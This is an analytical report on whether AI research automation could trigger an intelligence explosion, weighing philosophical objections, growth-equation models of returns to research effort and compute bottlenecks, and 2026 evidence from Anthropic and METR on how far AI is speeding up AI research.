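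The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that an argument which succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. The philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar objection about hardware in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. He points out that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, and he asks what anyone could mean by that. A measure of how much AI research a system can do would be more relevant than a transistor count or a general intelligence score.

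### Does general ability make a better designer?

An AI that is better than people at most things might still be worse at designing AI. By definition, an AGI can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work, but the exceptions could include skills needed to design AI, such as judging which research goals are worth pursuing. Anthropic found that Claude was still much worse than people at this.

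Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. He suggests that Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing produced the computer and the average person produced nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed what he designed, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence. He adds that it is not obvious that the gap was small or that Turing's machines could design anything. Finally, he notes that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation. Thorstad is right on each point. The example makes it plausible that ability sometimes matters a great deal, but it is far from establishing a law.

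Chollet argues that no single person could build an AI, because the knowledge and tools belong to a civilisation, and he expects that no single AI could build its superior either. He adds that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. He points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

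The Go result disproves the general rule that a single system cannot outdo an accumulated human tradition. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because Go has fixed rules and a computer can easily play millions of games and determine at once who won. Testing an idea for training a better model may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Yudkowsky allows for this to some extent. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, without new experiments in physics or biology, progress might become only 50 times faster. Even a much smaller factor would be enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. An AGI could also work with copies of itself, which could use the same tools and literature as human researchers.

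### Does each step get harder?

Research probably gets harder as a field advances. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the fish near the surface are caught first. He cites drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He also cites agriculture, where rich countries increased their research spending by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that using AI researchers would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them.

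The best reply is that, although ideas get harder to find, better AI also adds to the effort going into finding them. A company that develops a better AI in effect gets more or better AI researchers, whereas a drug company does not get more chemists each time it discovers a drug. Progress then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty does, which the growth equations in the next section describe. Even a small but steady rise in difficulty could outpace the growth in effort after enough rounds of improvement, as Thorstad says, but by then AI might be far beyond human level.

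Thorstad's second objection is that one bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a computation can run arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Chollet makes the same point in the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that self-improvement is real but expects another part of the system to hold it back. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing. One could also reply that a bottleneck like Thorstad's limits the speed but still allows a large jump, since a year's progress would take about five weeks if AI research went ten times faster.

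Thorstad's third objection is that computing power has grown exponentially while results in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil have improved at best linearly. But growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. Whether that is slow progress depends on what is being measured, and nobody has shown which scale corresponds to the ability to do AI research.

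Much of the disagreement comes from how much each writer thinks AI must improve. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which he thinks is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. He allows that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An advance of that size might be enough for a catastrophe, as *Colossus* illustrates.

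### Why better chips did not set off an explosion

Machines have helped to design better machines for decades. Engineers cannot place billions of transistors by hand, so they use software to lay out and check new chips. That software runs on existing chips and runs faster on the new ones. This history is a good reason to ask, as Vinding does in *When Machines Improve Machines*, whether machines designing machines would be such a radical shift.

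The growth from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion amounts to about 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years. The doublings did not speed up, and the feedback did not sustain them. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, halving about once a decade. Companies kept up the pace by spending far more money and hiring more people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had used the same history to argue that progress gets easier as systems improve, assuming that research effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad's figures contradict that assumption.

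Three things would have to be different for AI research to take off when chip design did not. First, AI would have to do nearly all of the research. Chip design software does much of the calculation, but people decide what to build and solve the problems the software cannot, so making the software a thousand times faster does not replace a thousand engineers. An AI researcher that became that much faster could do the work of a thousand researchers if it also chose the experiments and interpreted the results.

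Second, the improvements would have to take effect quickly. A better chip design is of little use until someone has built a factory, which may cost billions of dollars, and supplied it with materials and power. A new AI model needs only weeks or months of training and then runs on existing chips. This advantage lasts only while software can still be improved. If progress comes to depend on new hardware, it will be delayed by the need to build factories too.

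Third, research effort would have to grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Chip research became eighteen times harder, and people took more than four decades to adjust. If AI research became harder by the same factor, an AI company could in principle respond by running eighteen times as many copies of its model, or the same number of copies of a model that needs one-eighteenth of the computing power. Duplicated work and queues for chips would limit how much this helped.

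### What follows without numbers

Good's argument and Chalmers's more careful version of it establish that acceleration is possible. People do AI research with ordinary brains, there is no known reason why machines could not do it, and a machine that did it better could help to build one that did it better still. None of Thorstad's or Chollet's objections shows that the gains must shrink from the start. But neither version justifies Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers presents his as only a good initial case.

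The argument does not make acceleration certain. Both the sequence that grows a hundredfold and the one that stops at 21 per cent fit Good's description of machines designing better machines, and an explosion might never begin if people or the machines chose not to start it. The argument also applies equally to a loop that takes a month and one that takes ten years. Estimating the speed requires measuring how quickly AI research gets harder, how much research better AI can do, and how long each round takes.

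## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Several recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt an equation that economists use for research with diminishing returns. They draw on an influential version that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. One number in the equation represents Thorstad's objection that research gets harder, and another represents the reply that better AI supplies more researchers.

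### The growth equation

In Chan and colleagues' notation, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, meaning how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of compute yields, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra labour adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

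growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If a company keeps the same number of researchers and β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. To hold the growth rate steady, the company has to keep hiring, as chip companies did.

Full automation changes what E depends on. If AI systems do all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same, software that needs half as much computing per AI researcher lets the company run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

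growth rate = c · A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Each doubling of A now doubles the research staff, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every doubling. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Chan and colleagues express this comparison as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. A fully automated loop accelerates if r is above 1.

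Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain r as the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles. If one doubling of research effort eventually yields 1.4 doublings of software quality, an automated company gets back more labour than it put in. In this respect r resembles Yudkowsky's k for the nuclear reactor, but software quality keeps rising when r is below 1, though at a shrinking percentage rate, whereas a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out. With λ−β at −0.2, for instance, software quality eventually grows roughly as the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

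### Seventeen months or six years

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research, so r is about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. Since λ−β is 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. The first four doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months.

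For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the terms of the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software quality has risen 512-fold. Each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. In the equation, software quality therefore becomes infinite roughly two months after the tenfold speed-up.

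If λ−β is −0.2, as it would be with β still at 1.01 and λ at 0.81, each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before, and nine doublings take about 75 months. The table compares both cases with steady exponential growth. Only the 17-month total comes from Chan and colleagues. The other results are this report's own calculations using their formula.

| | λ−β = 0.39 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
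|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 75 months |
| Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times | the same | 0.29 times |

The first and last columns differ only in one exponent, by about 0.6. For two of the three research areas, the estimates of r are uncertain enough that either case is possible.

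The ratio r determines whether the loop accelerates, and the difference λ−β determines how sharply. If r stays at 1.39 but λ falls to 1, β is about 0.72 and the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.28. A tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17 (own arithmetic).

One reason to try λ = 1 is that λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory, since researchers working at the same time are likely to duplicate some of each other's work. A value of 1.40 implies that doubling the staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which isn't absurd for machines. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, argued in an afterthought to his 1985 paper on the future of AI that two experts are better in the same head than in the same room. People share their ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. But the estimates that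 Chan and colleagues average come from human research, so they are no evidence that machines have this advantage.

An r below 1 also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion because, as Ho and Whitfill note, r mainly governs the long run. Both examples start at today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones might speed up research at once. If automation immediately made progress ten times as fast, the fading loop would complete its nine doublings in seven and a half months instead of 75. At today's pace, they would take more than three years, so this would count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition even though r was below 1 throughout. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treat the initial speed-up as a separate parameter from r.

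### Solomonoff's infinity

Solomonoff had already found a finite-time singularity in the main part of that paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), using a model based on cheaper hardware rather than better software. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, which would come to include machines. In the model, people spend a fixed amount each year on adding artificial computer scientists. As the community grows, the price of computing falls faster, so the same money buys more artificial scientists.

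He counted from the point when 100 million dollars would buy machines equal to the entire human computer science community. He calculated that with spending of ten million dollars a year, the community would become infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to 21.5. A hundredfold difference in the budget therefore changed the wait by a factor of less than five, because most of the growth came from the falling price of computing.

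Solomonoff did not believe the infinity his equations produced. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down. The critical assumption, he wrote, was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To convey what that might be like, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and the other great inventions of the previous century all arriving in one year.

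Ord gives a simpler version of the model that leaves out the budget. AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, all the doublings happen within four years. In this version, each round of the loop has a definite length. Ord argues that models of an intelligence explosion need to track that length separately from the size of the gains.

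### Why the length of a round matters

In the growth equation, software quality rises smoothly, and every small gain immediately speeds up research. A real company has to find an improvement, build it into a model, test the model and put it to work before it benefits. Ord calls the time for one pass around this loop the generation time. He also writes the growth equation with a single exponent, 1+λ−β, which he calls r, but this section uses p to avoid confusion with λ/β. The fully automated equation is then dA/dt = cA^p, with p = 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example and 0.8 in the fading one. This equation has a singularity whenever p is above 1.

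That result depends on compounding the gains infinitely often. Suppose that every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a day. Only finitely many rounds can then fit between now and any future date, and each multiplies or adds to A by a finite amount. A is therefore finite on that date, however spectacular the gains in each round. Ord proves that a loop made of separate rounds has a singularity only if it meets two conditions, and that it always has one if it meets both:

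- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- A must eventually pass every finite level. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

The Zeno condition is strict, as two examples show. If the nth round takes 12/n² months, the rounds take 12, 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then take just under 20 months in total, so adding a single unit to A in each round is enough to make it infinite by then. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months, the rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but ten rounds take 35 months, a thousand take 90, and the total grows without limit. In that case there would be no singularity even if each round multiplied A by a million.

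Software quality in Chan and colleagues' example grows much more slowly if improvements arrive in rounds of fixed length. They report that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose the company can put better software to work only once every three months, and research continues between those dates at the speed the existing software allows. By this report's own calculation, with the same exponents and starting speed, software quality after 18 months is about 18 times its starting level, compared with about 1,900 times under the smooth equation. With three-month rounds, it passes 1,900 times only after 30 months, long after the smooth equation has reached infinity.

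This loop still accelerates. Software quality rises by 40 per cent in the first round and by more than 400 per cent in the tenth. Quality grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date, a middle case that Ord thinks other writers have neglected. Its doubling time falls towards zero because more and more doublings fit into each round. Anyone who tracked only the doubling time might think that a vertical asymptote was near, even though the generation time is constant.

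The middle case can also occur in smooth equations, although rarely. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, perhaps because researchers learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt = A log A, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 10 on a suitable scale, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, but it never becomes infinite. Ord concedes that any duplication of work or increase in difficulty could easily push a smooth process out of this narrow range. If the loop has rounds that cannot become arbitrarily short, however, one should expect this kind of growth whenever gains rise more than in proportion to A.

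### How short can a round get?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a lower estimate of how much the delay matters. Its central assumption is that software quality must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training must also become twice as fast for the whole loop to take half as long. Developers can do this by using one further doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of the whole loop therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

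That small delay assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. In a second calculation, training still takes 100 days when full automation arrives, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. With typical values, the time until the equations reach infinity then increases from about five months to about 16. Retraining also matters more in the most explosive cases. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of improvement, retraining means it takes two doublings.

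Forethought and Ord are mostly answering different questions. One can accept that training runs might shrink from 100 days to ten without much difficulty and still doubt that they can shrink to a minute, then a second, then a microsecond. Some improvements, such as better prompts or changes to the software that gives a model its tools, need no new training run. Ord notes that loops of this kind can take seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. At the other extreme, designing a new way to manufacture chips takes decades.

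If rounds reach a minimum length and each still improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially. Then AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, A grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate, until it levels off near a ceiling. The equations with a singularity might describe the second phase well but not the later ones.

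Ord points out that even without a singularity, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

### What the equation leaves out

Chan and colleagues ignore limits on compute and data to keep the derivation simple. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate how far extra labour can replace those chips. Holding compute constant also leaves out a possible source of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues model an economic loop in which more productive AI pays for more chips and data, which could relieve the shortages in the research loop.

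The assumption of full automation matters just as much. If people still provide nine-tenths of the effective research labour, doubling AI labour raises the total by only a tenth. E is then far from proportional to A, and an r above 1 does not yet imply acceleration. The feedback strengthens as AI does more of the work, unless the tasks left to people delay everything else.

A deeper problem is that the equation treats greater efficiency as greater intelligence. A gain in efficiency lets a company run more copies of a system it already has, but the copies may not think of anything the original could not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that if numbers can always replace talent, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's most accomplished researchers. The paper calls this implausible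 and models capability separately, as the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

Chan and colleagues try to account for capability by assuming that better training methods produce smarter systems, and that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain. They call that assumption "potentially questionable", and it could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill suggest that greater intelligence might help research far more than additional researchers would, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have improved much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

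Ord calls the process in the equation a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more productive. This is reasonable if the equation is right about labour, but if it overstates what many similar researchers can achieve, a real intelligence explosion could be slower than this bound.

The equation probably does overstate this when the numbers become extreme. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so infinite labour would bring infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many Radfords could not produce that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and make some discoveries in sequence. Economists designed the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year. Near the asymptote,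 researchers apply it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude in much less time, and nobody has tested it under those conditions.

Software quality may also reach a ceiling long before then. Even the best program for today's type of neural network might do much less than another design could with the same chips, and some skills may require data that nobody has collected. Diminishing returns alone cannot produce a ceiling in this equation, because with fixed exponents A rises for ever, even if more and more slowly. Davidson and Houlden therefore have to include the distance to the limits of software as a separate parameter.

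An infinite value also does not always mean unlimited intelligence. Ord gives the example of measuring an AI by the average time between its mistakes. If it stops making mistakes on some type of task, this measure becomes infinite, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100 per cent. The system could still be poor at everything else. Replacing A with its logarithm, however, cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

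Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop, which researchers can't yet measure. Slow progress could precede much faster progress later, and rapid acceleration could stop when the rounds reach their minimum length. Ord therefore treats a measured growth exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which the companies could measure more directly than intelligence.

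## How much of the loop is running in 2026

A fully automated research loop accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. No company has such a loop to measure, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did the research. They compare how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew. If both tripled every year, each doubling of effort produced one doubling of software quality, and r was about 1.

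### What the past suggests about r

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting each field's research papers per year. They measured results using existing estimates of how much less computing new software needs to match the performance of older software. For language models, the computing needed falls about threefold a year. Their central estimate of r is 1.89 for language models (90 per cent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

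Both halves of the comparison are rough. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a technique from computer vision. For results, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. Computer chess has better data, because the ratings of chess programs show progress over time. An earlier study of chess by Erdil and colleagues put r at 0.83, the lowest central figure among the published estimates that Karthik Tadepalli compares in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It is uncomfortable that the field with the best data gives the lowest estimate, even though chess programs are very different from language models.

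Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that avoids counting papers. They looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when each year its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it took about that share of the research budget. These figures give an r of about 0.96 (own arithmetic).

Counting compute as an input also lowers the estimates of r. If a company doubles its AI workforce but keeps the same stock of chips, and compute has two-thirds of the weight in a standard economic formula, total research input rises by only 26 per cent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that every estimate of r must then be divided by three, which puts all their central values below 1. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its interval would still be above 1.

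The growth of computing power may also have inflated the original estimates. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones with little. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers therefore depended on their employers buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues that found pre-training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5 times at small scale. If research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, the higher rate implies an r of about 1.07 and the lower rate 0.47 (own arithmetic). A company that stopped buying chips would lose the part of the gain that came from continuing to grow, but it would keep its present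 scale, so its r might not fall all the way to the lower figure.

Other errors lower the estimates of r instead. Most estimates ignore improvements in post-training and in the software that gives a model its tools. Academic research probably grew more slowly than research at the companies, so including it would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper replaces r with two numbers, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI produces with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

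In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion needs the returns to both efficiency and capability to be above 1, and the lower of the two eventually determines how fast progress goes. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people slow down the rest, which is Thorstad's bottleneck. If AI learns to do nearly every task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, so the AI workforce does not grow while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

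Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth. The most relevant one tracks how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Together, the four estimates suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth (0.92) by the logarithm of staff growth (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

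Capability returns take more steps to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Tadepalli uses the times skilled people needed for 96 of METR's tasks to infer that each doubling puts roughly 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work within reach of AI. Better software accounts for just under half of the growth in horizons and extra compute for the rest. Only the software part counts here because the analysis holds compute fixed. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

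That figure stays above 1 even if any one input is quite pessimistic. It would fall to about 1.35 if extra work on one research task could not make up at all for a shortage on another. It would be about 1.4 (own arithmetic) if very long tasks were as common as the most pessimistic value in Tadepalli's range implies, and both changes together would push it below 1. A more basic worry is the assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, because the horizon is only the task length at which the model fails half the time.

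Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the published ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and the model also leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments. The comparison between the two returns is more reliable, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows affected the results more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

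### Can more researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the shortage that Tadepalli leaves out. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they used the companies' responses to estimate the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and a growing AI workforce can keep speeding up research on the same hardware. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the hardware eventually limits the speed of research.

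Whitfill and Wu first measured computing by raw power and found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means chips and researchers can easily replace each other. They then measured it by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but the leading models grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The elasticity on this measure was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

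The same 27 observations are therefore compatible with opposite answers, and Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. They have better data for raw computing power, but if the version based on it were right, adding the size of training runs should have made no difference. Instead, adding it reversed the result.

The experiment-based version also depends most on the weakest data, because companies do not publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, because a press report had given that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an experiment. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect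 the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Even if chips and researchers are complements, software progress may speed up a lot before chips limit it. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83. With today's chips and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software progress would become about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 12 days. But this result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, progress could become at most twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, and could not speed up at all with an elasticity of zero (own arithmetic). Whether compute prevents an explosion therefore depends on how strongly labour and compute complement each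 other, which Whitfill and Wu's data are not enough to determine.

Researchers might also find ways around the limit. Chan and colleagues note that developers already use much smaller models to predict how large ones will behave, and AI researchers might get better at this. In the experiment-based version, more efficient algorithms would not overcome the limit by themselves, because they improve the largest training runs and the experiments equally.

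### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop, with people still in it, is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or hardware. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

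They put the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5 from the relationship between a model's compute and its score. The research gain per point must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The loop would accelerate if each point added more than about 15 per cent to research effort. When researchers make algorithms three times as efficient, a model gains about seven points. Seven gains of 15 per cent roughly triple research effort, which is the increase needed to triple efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

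To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, and one influential study found that it made programmers less productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent.

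They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would mean a gain of only about 4 per cent a point. Engineers' productivity also overstates the gain to research as a whole, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. But 9 per cent a point is an average, and the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

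The 15 per cent threshold is less certain than a comparison with 9 per cent suggests. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold at small scale to tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the loop has already passed it. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.5-fold for the leading models, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent (own arithmetic). OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress than the calculation assumes, which would also raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is a reasonable best guess, but it depends heavily on the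 same uncertain growth rate that dominates Tadepalli's results.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures about its own loop. Its R&D Automation Index divides its model research and development into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it took and rates how far AI had automated it. Campbell (2026) reported in September that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision, and put the share at 1 per cent in March.

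Tadepalli points out that Anthropic released only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the rating. A share of the work also does not measure speed. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 35 per cent faster (own arithmetic). The same caution applies to Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, since writing code is only part of research.

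According to internal figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents that individual Anthropic employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees by August. Yet agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. Sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Thorstad and Chollet both predicted that some slow part would hold up the rest, and at Anthropic human attention is one such part. Removing the waits entirely would make these sessions about five times as fast, which suggests how much time further automation could save.

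The best outside evidence comes from a METR study of Anthropic in November 2026. METR examined training information, computing capacity and results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Using the company's own index of test results, METR found that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI use in research and development, and did not think that growth in compute explained the change.

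Some Anthropic employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If these estimates accurately measured research productivity, the loop might already have passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. But the pace of progress has only doubled, which is a good reason not to interpret them that way. People may overestimate their own gains, and a researcher who finishes an analysis in an hour may still wait days for chips.

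The estimate of a doubling could be too high, since the index consists of easily verified tasks and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also warned that the estimate could understate future gains if AI takes over more of the research. For now, Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. A gain of this size can come from partial automation even if r is below 1, so it does not show whether the gains will compound.

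Readers have to take more on trust than usual, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

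### How well AI works alone

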